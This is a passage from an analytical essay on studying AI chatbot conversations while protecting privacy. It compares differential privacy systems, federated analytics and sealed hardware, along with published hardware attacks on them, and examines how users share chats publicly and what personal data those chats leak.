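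The Gemini study produced roughly 800 clusters, with names such as "Cake Photography: Focus on Realistic Digital Staging", and answered 21 yes-or-no questions about how people wrote their requests. To find out which artists people asked Gemini to imitate, the researchers counted mentions of the 200 artists most searched for on Google, and Rembrandt came first. No one on the team looked at any images or prompts, so no one could check the AI's labels against the conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues therefore treat the results as evidence of directions and rough rankings rather than precise values.

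### Testing the guarantee against a simple attack

Liu and colleagues also tested how much Urania leaked in practice. They wrote 100 artificial conversations. One was a sensitive conversation about health, and the others covered food, travel, homework and general health. They ran Urania 200 times, including the sensitive conversation in half of the runs, and did the same with a simplified copy of Clio. An attacker measured how closely any published summary resembled the sensitive conversation, and guessed that it was present when the resemblance was strong.

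The attack's score was the probability that a run with the sensitive conversation would show a closer resemblance than a run without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the copy of Clio. Knop and Liu conclude that Urania offers "significantly stronger protection".

The test is too weak to support that conclusion. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone would typically move each score by about 0.04, so the gap could be luck. The copy of Clio also lacked the real system's instructions to omit private details, its minimum cluster sizes and its final privacy check. Urania ran at ε = 21, where the mathematical guarantee offers almost no protection. A low score there shows only that a crude attack failed. Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that carefully designed conversations might do better against either system. The case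 for Urania rests on its proof, and how much privacy the proof guarantees depends on the chosen ε.

### One conversation or one person

Urania's proof also provides only record-level privacy, because the two datasets it compares differ by one conversation. User-level privacy would require the published result to be almost as likely if all of a person's conversations were removed. Knop and Liu blur this difference when they describe ε as a limit on "any single user's contributions", since the paper's guarantee limits the effect of one conversation.

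The difference matters because people return to the same subjects. When δ is zero, removing k conversations can change the odds by a factor of up to e^(kε), so the ε for a person is k times the ε for a single conversation. Someone with 40 conversations in the Gemini study would have a limit of 1.6 instead of 0.04, which is still useful, though it could let a 50% suspicion rise to 83%. But if the ε for one conversation were 5, a person with five conversations would have a limit of about 25, which provides practically no protection.

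A release threshold has the same weakness if it counts conversations. Suppose the threshold is 66 and a model picks out "Pell" as a keyword in 70 of the programmer's conversations. The name would probably pass, even though she is the only person who mentioned it. Clio has no privacy proof, but it guards against this by also requiring a minimum number of accounts.

The problem grows over time. If a company publishes a Urania report every month, each conversation appears in only one report, so its ε stays the same, but a regular user has conversations in all twelve reports a year, and her privacy loss adds up.

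Liu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave user-level privacy to future work. Sixteen months later, several of the same researchers introduced a successor in *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026), which still protects single documents by default. They write that user-level methods are well studied, but that they don't yet know how useful their system's results would be with those methods. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes another Google system, which runs in sealed hardware and does have a user-level guarantee. Slides from a 2026 USENIX talk give the guarantee's ε as 1 for discovering new labels.

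### DP-SPIN and a fixed list of concepts

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, September 2026) introduced DP-SPIN, a system that offers user-level privacy by limiting what each person can contribute before it counts anything. The analyst starts with a fixed list of concepts instead of clusters. Each concept has a name and a description, and is drawn from public data or from a separate set of records that the study won't report on.

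The company then scores each private record against the list. A record can count towards only a few concepts (three in Razeghi's main experiments), and its scores can't add up to more than 1. The programmer's conversation might get 0.7 for "failed builds" and 0.3 for "library updates".

For user-level privacy, DP-SPIN adds up all of a person's weights and shrinks the total if it exceeds a limit B, a step called clipping. If z is the list of her totals and |z| is their sum, her contribution becomes:

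B × z / max(B, |z|)

Suppose she has 40 conversations, and their weights come to 24 for failed builds, 12 for software testing and 4 for recipes. With B = 1, DP-SPIN divides each weight by 40, giving 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Removing her from the data then changes the topic totals by a combined 1, as it would if she had 4,000 conversations. Laplace noise of scale B/ε therefore protects her entire history. At ε = 1, this noise is no larger than the noise that protected a single conversation in the count of 240.

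Clipping each person's contribution to B = 1 gives someone with 40 conversations no more weight than someone with one, so the totals reflect how people divide their attention more than how often they use the assistant. A larger B gives frequent users more weight but requires proportionally more noise. The limit will probably matter more for AI assistants than it did in Razeghi's experiments, which used consumer complaints, Amazon beauty reviews and Yelp restaurant reviews. Some people have hundreds of conversations with an assistant, but few write hundreds of beauty reviews. The user-level experiments covered only Amazon and Yelp because the complaints had no stable user identifiers.

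DP-SPIN next adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to every concept's total and keeps the highest few, usually ten. Choosing them uses no additional ε because the totals are already noisy. For a very long list, the system can instead draw concepts at random one at a time, with each concept's chance of selection proportional to e^(εC/2B), where C is its true total and ε is the amount used for that draw. It then adds noise only to the selected concepts' totals rather than to thousands that won't be used, but the draws use up part of the overall ε.

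Razeghi calls the result a semantic plan. It contains the names and descriptions of the chosen concepts, with their noisy totals. A language model writes the report from this plan and some public instructions. One summary of the Amazon reviews listed "easy application", "sensitive skin" and "waste money" as themes with high support. These labels came from the fixed list, and no reviewer's sentence reached the model.

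A report can meet the privacy guarantee and still be false. A model that has seen nothing private could invent a concept that isn't in the plan, or claim that testing came up more often than failed builds when the totals show the reverse. Razeghi therefore adds an automatic checker, which compares each concept, number, comparison and ranking in the draft with the plan. If the draft fails, the model tries again with the checker's feedback. After a set number of failures, the system fills in a standard template instead. The checker uses only the plan and public rules, so retries don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

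Urania has no such check on its descriptions, but DP-SPIN's checker can only confirm that a report matches the plan. If the scoring step confuses failed builds with failed tests, or the noise pushes a minor concept into the top ten, the checker will approve a report that repeats the mistake.

### Topics that nobody listed

DP-SPIN can only report concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. Suppose an update to Corvane breaks thousands of builds in one week, and the analyst's list from the previous month contains "failed builds" but not "Corvane". The report would show the rise in failed builds but not its cause. OpenAI's fixed categories have the same limitation.

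In return, a fixed list makes results comparable. "Failed builds" means the same thing in March and April, so an analyst can track it over time or compare two products. Urania forms new clusters on every run, so a cluster from March may have no counterpart in April. Conversations about one concept can also end up in several clusters, so adding up cluster sizes won't give a reliable total. Razeghi treats discovering groups and measuring known concepts as separate goals that need different statistics, which seems right.

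How much Urania can discover depends on its keyword list. If the list comes from the private conversations, it can include "Corvane" once enough people mention the library. If the list comes only from public data, Urania could still cluster the Corvane conversations, but it would have to describe them in more general words. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and the published topic was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the list didn't include the word "Russian".

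Later systems try to combine discovery with prior knowledge. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHIP* that private discovery misses rare categories, and that the quality of a fixed list depends on the guesses used to write it. Their system first looks for categories in the data that pass a release threshold. It then prompts an AI model with general knowledge of the subject to suggest categories that might be missing, without showing it any of the conversations at this step.

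CALLIOPE drops private clustering, which Cohen and colleagues found produced poor groups at small ε. One model extracts keywords from each conversation, and a second model proposes topics using only the keywords that pass a noisy threshold. The system sorts the conversations into these topics and repeats the process within each one. As ε gets smaller, fewer keywords pass and the topics become more general. If none pass, the second model has to suggest topics from its own knowledge, which are in effect a fixed list.

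A company could also use private discovery to update DP-SPIN's list. Razeghi's proof still holds if a differentially private process produces the new labels and its privacy loss counts towards the total ε. The company might discover topics in one month's conversations and measure them in the next. "Corvane" would then appear on the list a month late, after dozens of people had run into the same fault.

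## Keeping raw conversations on devices or in sealed hardware

Urania and DP-SPIN limit what readers can learn from a published result, but not what the company can learn, because it holds the raw conversations and runs the analysis. The programmer has no way of finding out if an employee reads her transcript or an engineer forgets to add the noise.

To keep the company from seeing raw data, a system can leave the data on people's own devices or process it on a server inside hardware that the server's operator can't see into. Google has tried both and published the details.

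### Federated analytics

Ramage and Mazzocchi (2020), in *Federated Analytics*, introduced a way to compute statistics over data held on many devices so that the analyst sees only the combined result. Their main example was Now Playing, a feature of Google's Pixel phones that recognises nearby music using a song database stored on the phone. Google wanted to know which songs phones recognised most often, without learning what any one person had heard. When a phone was idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, Google's server could invite it to join a round with several hundred others. Each phone calculated its figures and sent them encrypted, and the server could decrypt only the total. The first database update based on these totals increased song recognition by 5% across all Pixel phones.

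The encryption method, secure aggregation, hides each number behind random values that cancel out in the sum. Suppose Emily has heard a song 12 times and Zheng has heard it 5 times. They secretly agree on a random number, such as 300, which Emily adds to her count and Zheng subtracts from his:

(12 + 300) + (5 − 300) = 17

The server receives 312 and −295, which reveal nothing separately, and learns only that the total is 17.

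Users still had to trust the operator's server. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) describe a dishonest operator who puts one real phone in a round with simulated phones that all report zero, so the total equals the real phone's number. Some federated systems didn't use secure aggregation at all and relied on the server to add up the messages and immediately delete them. Either way, users could not inspect how the server combined their data, as Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) acknowledge in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*.

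A phone can protect its user's data by adding noise before sending it, but the noise adds up across phones. If 10,000 phones each add Laplace noise at ε = 1 to a count of 0 or 1, the typical error in the total is about 141 (√(2 × 10,000)), compared with about 1.4 if a trusted server adds the noise once to the total. Google added noise on phones to find new words for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Against a server that looked at individual messages, the guarantee was only ε = 10 per phone per day, which could let the server's confidence in a suspicion rise from 50% to 99.995%. The process took weeks and often found no new words in languages with few users.

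Phones also can't run the largest AI models, so federated analytics worked better for counting songs and words than for finding out what people's conversations were about.

### Sealing the server

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. The processor encrypts the program's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets scrambled data. The processor also computes a digest of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs a report containing that digest. In a process called remote attestation, a phone can check the report to confirm what a distant server is running before sending it anything.

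Google calls the combination of these environments with federated analytics "confidential federated analytics". Google first used it in Gboard, where it could add the noise on the server and prove to phones that it would do so. Van Overveldt and Ramage report that ε fell to ln 3, or about 1.1, per phone per week, which means that a 50% suspicion could rise to at most 75%. The new system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

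In October 2025, Google Research added a language model and called the result "provably private insights". It first used the system on transcripts from Recorder, a Pixel app that records and transcribes speech.

### One voice note's path through the system

Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* includes a sample transcript in which a user records a reminder to call an insurance office about a client's claim, along with the client's name, address and policy number. If the user has turned on Recorder's "Improve for everyone" setting, which allows Google to analyse some of their transcripts, the system could select this one without the client's agreement.

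The phone first downloads an encryption key and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the note, their privacy settings, and how many times they may use it. The phone checks that a public, tamper-resistant log includes both the policy and the software of the key management service that issued the key. Because of the log, Google can't secretly give one phone a weaker policy than the others. The phone then encrypts the note, attaches the policy and uploads both.

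The encrypted note is kept in ordinary storage. The key management service runs in its own trusted execution environment and releases the decryption key only to a program whose attestation report matches the policy. It also tracks how programs have used the data, so that nobody can average out the noise by repeating the analysis. Restarting the service to erase this record would also destroy the keys. Each key has an expiry date, after which the service deletes it and the note becomes unreadable.

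An approved program now decrypts the note inside a trusted execution environment and gives it to Gemma 3, one of Google's open models. The model might output "reminder" when prompted for the type of recording. The program processes one upload at a time and resets the model after each, so the client's details can't carry over into the next output.

Other approved programs count the labels, add noise and drop any label that falls below a release threshold. "Reminder" would probably pass, while a rare label such as Tandon's joke example, "alien encounter", would not. Google's analysts receive only the noisy totals.

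The system also has to limit how much one upload can add to the totals, and choosing that limit can leak information. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the system sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of labels per upload. An attacker mixes Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that have one label and 17 that have two. When the uploads are sorted by number of labels, Alice's is 83rd, so the limit reveals whether hers has one label or two. Google's system avoids this by using a differentially private method to choose the limit from a random subset of uploads, which it leaves out of the final count.

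Outsiders can find the approved programs in the public log, build them from the published source code, and check that the digests match. The access policy leaves out the prompt, so they can't tell from it what Google asked the model. Google Research argues that the omission doesn't affect privacy, since even a question designed to single out one user would produce only a noisy total.

### What the system can handle

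Cheu and colleagues explain that Google's system for discovering Recorder labels protects a single upload from a single device, although Google describes its ε of 1 as user-level. The protection is user-level only if each person uses one device and it sends one upload in the period the guarantee covers. Cheu and colleagues were working on a way to group each user's uploads on the server.

The model is also small. Tandon says Google's production systems use the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on ordinary processors, in batches of up to about 100,000 inputs. Speed and memory limits make it hard to use models with more than 20 billion parameters. A small model is likely to mislabel more transcripts than a large one, and nobody can read the transcripts to count the mistakes. Google plans to add specialised AI chips with similar protections, which could also let it run private clustering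 like Urania's inside the sealed hardware.

For now, the system produces only counts of labels, which can show usage patterns but not reusable findings.

### Zero-trust aggregation

A trusted execution environment has to decrypt the voice note to label it, so anyone who breaks into the environment can read the note. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a Google system that keeps individual data encrypted even there. In simplified form, each phone adds a secret key k to its number m, and the server adds up the messages:

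Σ(m + k) = Σm + Σk

The server can recover the total from the sum of the keys without learning any single key. Small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total, which already includes noise when decrypted. The real system uses lattice-based encryption, which is more elaborate but also allows addition. Each phone sends one message and can then disconnect, whereas Google's earlier secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds. The server still runs in a trusted execution environment, which proves that the server runs the published code. An attacker who broke into the server would find encrypted numbers and a noisy total.

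This method is limited to adding numbers. No model on the server can read an encrypted transcript, so the phone would have to label the voice note itself, using a model small enough to run there. Google plans to start with a much simpler task, measuring the accuracy of the classifiers in SafetyCore, an Android service that helps apps detect unwanted content. Gascón and Raykova say Google is looking for ways to support other computations.

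### Attacks on the processors

Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of the processors these systems rely on. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the traffic. The memory encryption scrambles the same data in the same way each time, so they could recognise repeated values and work out secret keys. One was an Intel key for signing attestation reports, which let them make an unprotected program look protected. They also extracted signing keys from a program running under AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology Google uses for Recorder.

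In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) use a newer device, which costs $159 in parts, to discard updates on their way to memory, so the processor keeps using old data. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates, where nobody can tell that the latest entry is missing. The device takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack needs only software. The attack affects both Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel servers an attacker can also forge attestation reports.

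Some attacks don't require tampering with the memory hardware. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), an attack called Mior read and changed protected memory on an AMD server in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker needs control of the server's low-level software and a device such as a graphics card. In a second test, the researchers made a malicious program's attestation report describe a harmless program. A dishonest operator might use such a report to get Google's key service to release the key to the voice note. AMD has developed a fix for Mior and planned to send it to server makers in December 2026.

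AMD does not plan to fix the flaw behind TEE.fail. Its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues also excluded physical attacks from the threats Google's design covers, partly because they required "a very high degree of sophistication". That reason is much weaker now that the designs for a $159 device are public. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what this hardware is supposed to protect against.

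A better defence of Google's design is that an attacker needs both a flaw in the hardware and control of the server, whereas in an ordinary data centre control of the server is enough. Sealed hardware therefore still makes spying harder, though not impossible for the people users might worry about most. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery, and law enforcement agencies that compel access as threats. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, but this is little help to a user who distrusts the data centre's owner. Zero-trust aggregation is a more complete answer, at least for computing sums.

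An operator can also learn about users' data without breaking the encryption. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which the system counts which apps people use on which kinds of phone. An attacker submits fake uploads for five combinations, including Reddit on Android, and then adds a real person's upload. The encrypted message between two servers is 190 bytes long if that person also uses Reddit on Android, but 217 bytes if they use it on an iPhone, because the message needs an extra entry. Google now adds a random amount of padding to these messages. The paper also proposes a defence against a similar attack based on memory use, but leaves leaks through message timing and memory access patterns to future work.

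### Who can check the code

Very few Recorder users could build Google's software and compare digests, but they don't all need to. Phones check the public log automatically, and one outside expert who finds a bad program there can warn everyone. But an expert can confirm which code is running and still miss a flaw in it. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems when it reviewed a similar system that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp. Eight of them could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta paid for that review, and publishing code doesn't guarantee that specialists will examine it.

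The proof also covers only the server. Eichner and colleagues note that the phone's apps may be proprietary and that the part of the system on the phone can't offer the same kind of proof. Google publishes its code for that part, but users still have to trust that the app sends nothing else.

### Conversations that companies already hold

Recorder transcripts start on the user's phone, but most chatbot conversations happen on a company's servers. The programmer's conversation with Claude is already in Anthropic's logs, so analysing a copy in sealed hardware wouldn't hide it from Anthropic. The hardware could still keep the conversation from the analysts who run the study and let outsiders verify that the published totals include the promised noise. That would be better than relying on the company's word, but a much smaller improvement than Recorder users get.

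The benefit would be greater if the assistant itself ran in sealed hardware. Meta's WhatsApp system already does this for features such as message summaries, and Google's Private AI Compute does it for some uses of its Gemini models. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a protected memory that works across a user's devices. Outsiders can't yet check Private AI Compute as thoroughly as the Recorder system. Google relied on an outside auditor, NCC Group, for the first release and promised more independent checks later. NCC Group (2025) reported reasonable coverage of everything it was asked to review, but noted limits for several components.

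If a company's assistant worked this way and the company kept no readable copy of the conversations, it could not run Clio on its logs as Anthropic does now. It would need something like Google's system even to learn what people used the assistant for. Neither the company nor the public would see the programmer's fix unless she chose to publish it.

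## Letting users choose which conversations to publish

The programmer at Pell may be the only person who knows that her forty minutes with the assistant produced something worth publishing. Clio would group the conversation with others about failed builds, and a release threshold would drop her fix. She knows which suggestion worked, who else might need it, and which parts of the conversation she would rather keep private.

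Supporters of open data conclude that users should decide which of their conversations to publish. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, start from the principle that people own their conversations and should be able to give them to the public. They also point out that outside researchers have fallen far behind the companies that hold the conversations.

Unlike a cluster description, a full transcript also lets other people check a claim and ask new questions. The Stanford researchers in Anthropic's pilot could not compare the AI's labels with the Claude conversations, but anyone can compare labels with the transcripts in a public collection such as WildChat, which dates from 2023. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh used WildChat to study literature in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), and found that more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations involved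 generating fiction. One user had reworked a story about a news editor called Meredith Lexington in more than 30 conversations, and the researchers could show which words changed each time. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used 100,000 WildChat transcripts to study how AI fails its users. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) turns published coding sessions into tests by recreating the situation a real developer started from and giving the work to a new agent.

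### What each kind of sharing asks of users

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to two chatbots, one running GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4, in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept an agreement that covered collecting, using and publishing their data, and then confirm the words "I agree that my data may be published or shared" in a pop-up. By May 2024, the researchers had 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses.

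The wording is clear, but the user agrees to publish everything before she knows what she will say. She doesn't pick out individual conversations that might help somebody. Some users may also have had few alternatives, since about a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia or China, where OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT.

The offer also affected what the collection contains. In a sample of the English conversations, 62% were creative writing and under 7% were coding. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that required registration. Later releases include huge spikes in traffic, much of which was not conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out everything from September 2024 onwards.

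Other collections are built from conversations that users shared by link. ChatGPT and its competitors let a user create a web page containing a conversation and send the address to someone. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, for these addresses. They copied the pages with an automated browser and published 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude.

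These users did choose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues also consider it an advantage that the users didn't know researchers would read them, since people behave differently when they know they are being watched. But not knowing also weakens the users' consent. Someone who sends a colleague a link has agreed to let him read the conversation and accepted some risk that he will pass it on, but she has not obviously agreed to appear in a research collection that anyone can download.

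ShareLM, a browser extension that Don-Yehiya and colleagues built, gives users much more information. After they install it and accept the terms, a banner shows when it is recording, and they can pause the recording. Their conversations stay on their computer for 24 hours, and they can delete any of them during that time. The extension then uploads the rest to a server, which runs a script to remove names, addresses and phone numbers before the team publishes the conversations.

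ShareLM is therefore opt-in when the user installs it but opt-out for each conversation after that, so a user who forgets about it publishes everything. An earlier extension, ShareGPT, required a click to share each conversation and collected over 400,000 of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider dropping the click an improvement because it saves effort. It seems more like a loss for finding useful knowledge, since the click showed that somebody thought the conversation was worth sharing.

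Programmers have a way to share their sessions that suits reusable findings better. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who have turned on Entire, a tool that records their work with coding agents and stores the logs alongside the project's code. It includes only public projects whose licences allow redistribution. By September 2026, it had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects.

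Each log is linked to the code that the developer kept. A reader can see what the agent tried, where the user objected (users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all prompts) and which change the user saved. If Pell's project were public, another programmer could find the setting that fixed the Corvane build and try it on their own machine. But companies like Pell usually keep their code private, so SWE-chat would never include the session that produced the fix.

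Not all published coding sessions come from such a deliberate choice. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions from SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files in the project folder. The researchers found the SpecStory sessions by searching public GitHub projects. Some developers presumably meant to publish them, while others may have uploaded the whole folder without thinking about the chats inside.

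Researchers can also ask people for their entire chat history. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who requested their ChatGPT histories and donated about 138,000 conversations for a small payment. The researchers explained the risks and obtained explicit consent. They don't share the data with anyone and will delete it within three years of finishing the project. This protects the donors much better than WildChat protected its users, but the public receives only the researchers' conclusions.

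Even when users choose what to share, withdrawing it later is difficult. In the consent form for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), researchers warned donors that they could not delete a history on request because they kept no record of whose it was. Keeping such a record makes deletion possible, but it also makes the data more revealing. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers went back to 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories and asked for their records from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. With participants' consent, they matched the two to look for signs of AI use in paid work, a use few people would think of when exporting their chats.

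### The ChatGPT and Grok sharing features

In 2025, OpenAI tried something close to what open-data supporters want. ChatGPT users could make a conversation findable through search engines, so a programmer with a broken build might have found someone else's fix on Google. Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears* quotes an OpenAI statement that the purpose was to "help people discover useful conversations". To publish a chat, a user first chose to share it, which created a link, and then ticked a box to let search engines list it.

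The magazine Fast Company soon reported that it had found thousands of these conversations in Google's results. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, puts the number at more than 4,500 and says that some were highly personal. Morris (2025), in *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*, says that the chats did not identify their users directly, but that several contained details that would help someone identify them.

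OpenAI at first defended the feature's labels as "sufficiently clear". On 31 July 2025, it announced that it was withdrawing the feature, which it said had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend to". It also began trying to get the conversations removed from search results.

Nobody knows how many of the 4,500 conversations were published by accident. Some users probably wanted an audience, but Fast Company raised the possibility that others had only meant to send a chat to friends or family. The two steps let people decide where a conversation would appear, but neither required them to reread it, and someone who remembers asking for help with their CV may forget that the chat includes the CV itself.

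Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, lacked even the second step. When a user pressed "share", perhaps to email herself a copy, Grok created a link and, without warning, put it on its public website, where search engines could find it. By late August 2025, Nolan reports, search engines had listed more than 370,000 Grok chats, including medical questions, business details and at least one password. Forbes contacted two of the users, and neither had known their chats were public.

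ChatGPT had far more users than Grok, so its tick box probably prevented a lot of accidental publication. But a second click is weak evidence that a user understands what they are publishing.

Public chats also attract marketers. According to Forbes, some were discussing scripted Grok conversations that would mention their products and might improve their search rankings. A published chat that looks like a user's own discovery could therefore be an advertisement.

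### What people leave in the chats they share

Researchers can use shared links to measure how carefully people choose which conversations to publish. In *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 conversations that they had collected in August 2025 from links in web archives and search engines. About 87% came from ChatGPT, and the rest from Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

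The researchers kept only the users' messages. A program first found items with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced them with placeholders. An AI model running on the researchers' own computer then looked for details without a fixed format, such as a passing mention of an illness, and rated how risky each one was.

It found private information in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Locations made up 39% of the findings, and profile details such as names and jobs another 25%. The model rated about three-quarters of the findings low-risk and 247 critical, a category that includes passwords, access keys and health records of identifiable people.

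The true share is probably higher than 8.1%. Three privacy experts checked a sample of 200 conversations and found private information in 31 of the 117 that the model had labeled clean. If those 117 were typical, roughly 30% of all the conversations would contain private information, though the sample is small. Mollaeefar and colleagues also expect private disclosure to be more common in chatbot conversations generally, because their data includes only chats that people thought fit to share.

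Private information was more common in long conversations. The researchers had to split 2,036 of the longest into pieces for the model, and 407 of these conversations (20%) contained private information. Of the 1,182 private details in those 407 conversations, 60% appeared in the last quarter of the user's messages, and each of the other quarters had between 12% and 15%.

One explanation is that people become less careful as a conversation goes on. The researchers also consider a more ordinary possibility, that people give specifics late because solving the problem requires them. The programmer might describe the fault in general terms at first, and paste in the full log with Pell's server name only after the easy suggestions had failed.

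The 60% figure may also result partly from the method. The researchers located each detail by dividing the position of its message by the total number of messages. If they counted from one, a chat with only one message would have all its details in the last quarter. A few conversations with dozens of details each could also dominate the total. I find the pattern plausible, but 407 conversations are weak evidence for a general rule about people's behavior.

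If the pattern is real, it is hard to publish a useful excerpt safely. The working fix also tends to come near the end, so the programmer can't protect herself by sharing only the last few messages. She would have to read the assistant's replies carefully too. When Mollaeefar and colleagues checked conversations by hand, they found private details in some replies where the chatbot had remembered an earlier conversation, so sharing one chat can expose something the user said in another.

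WildChat's creators also ran the conversations through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and removes names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details, before publishing them. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined what remained in 5,000 English conversations, each from a different IP address. A commercial detector found personal information in over 70% of users' queries. GPT-4 labelled the same conversations by topic, and almost 15% of queries mentioned something sensitive that such detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use.

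The 70% overstates the risk because the detector counted every name it recognised, including characters' names in the many stories people requested. Even a human reader often can't tell whether a character in an erotic story is based on a real neighbour. The figure can't be compared directly with the 8.1% in *Chatbot Confessions*, which excludes public figures and other public information.

But the researchers also found a real passport number, access keys for online services, and private emails that users had pasted in. The detector flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People making such requests are probably thinking about the text or code and don't feel they are revealing anything about themselves.

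ShareChat and SWE-chat also used Presidio, so they probably still contain some of the same kinds of personal information it missed elsewhere. ShareChat added an AI model to check the results, and SWE-chat added a scanner for passwords and access keys, which matter most in coding sessions.

### People who never agreed

In one of the WildChat emails, apparently part of a business negotiation, the writer tells a man called Dan (Mireshghallah and colleagues changed the names) that someone else has "agreed to 1.75 instead of 2.00". The user who pasted it in had clicked to confirm that "my data" could be published, but nobody asked Dan or the other negotiator, whose information is also in the email. The same sample includes a teacher's letter of recommendation that gives a student's mark, and a question from a man whose girlfriend had posted a video with another boy.

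Better consent forms can't solve this, because a chat can also expose people who never see the form. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity to people who donate their chats. The idea is that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. It applies at least as strongly to Dan, who had no part in the decision to donate and may never learn of it.

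People have always written about their bosses and partners on public forums, but someone writing a post knows that strangers will read it and can leave the boss out. Someone asking an assistant for help with a difficult reply will paste in the boss's whole email, because the assistant needs it. The programmer's log raises a similar problem for her employer. The server name and the code belong to Pell, and the programmer may have no right to publish either.

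Asking everyone mentioned in a conversation for consent would be impractical, and contacting them could reveal that the user had discussed them with a chatbot. A more workable rule would let users reveal details about themselves but require details about anyone else to be removed before publication unless that person has agreed.

### Scanning, rewriting and delay

Both privacy studies recommend warning users before they expose personal details. Mireshghallah and colleagues want software on the user's device to detect such details and alert the user before the user sends them to the company. Mollaeefar and colleagues propose scanning a chat before the user shares it.

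Scanning works best for things with a recognisable format, such as many access keys. A scanner could find a key in the programmer's log and offer to remove it. Details that depend on context are harder to find. The model in *Chatbot Confessions* missed 31 of the 100 sampled conversations in which the experts found something private. Such a model would have to detect, for example, that "a twelve-person firm that makes software for vets" could identify Pell.

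False alarms are also a problem. If a scanner flagged 70% of queries, as the detector did in *Trust No Bot*, most people would soon click past the warning. A scanner would be more useful if it highlighted the exact passages so that users could judge each one. The highlights would also give users a reason to reread the conversation, which ChatGPT's tick box did not.

For the programmer, I think a short write-up would usually be better to publish than the conversation. The assistant could draft it, as in Stack Overflow for Agents, and include the version of Corvane that broke the build, the error message without the server name, and the setting that fixed it. It would leave out most details about other people, because the fix has nothing to do with them. The programmer could also make an informed decision much more easily after checking a short text than after reviewing forty minutes of conversation.

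Rewriting removes evidence. Readers can no longer see which other fixes failed, or notice if the assistant has misdescribed what happened. They can test a fix to code, but would have more trouble checking a user's account of how she won an appeal against a tax bill. A rewritten finding is also useless to researchers like Gupta and colleagues, who needed users' own words to study how people use AI. Such research still requires transcripts, and therefore stricter protection for the people in them.

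A delay before publication gives users time to reconsider while deletion still works. ShareLM's 24-hour delay is a sensible minimum, but it helps only if users review their chats. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the extension on ten people, only half said they had opened the list of saved chats to rate or delete any. A longer delay would give users more time to notice a problem, but it would also hold back a fix that other programmers may need that week.

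Withdrawing a conversation after publication is much less effective. ShareLM users can ask the team to remove a conversation, but the team warns that someone has very likely already downloaded an older version of the dataset. OpenAI could work with search engines to remove ChatGPT links from their results, but copies remained in web archives. Mollaeefar and colleagues found conversations through such archives, but decided not to publish them and to delete their own copies after the study. Yan and colleagues also found such links in a web archive, but they put the conversations online for anyone to download and are still adding more.

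## The case for keeping conversations confidential

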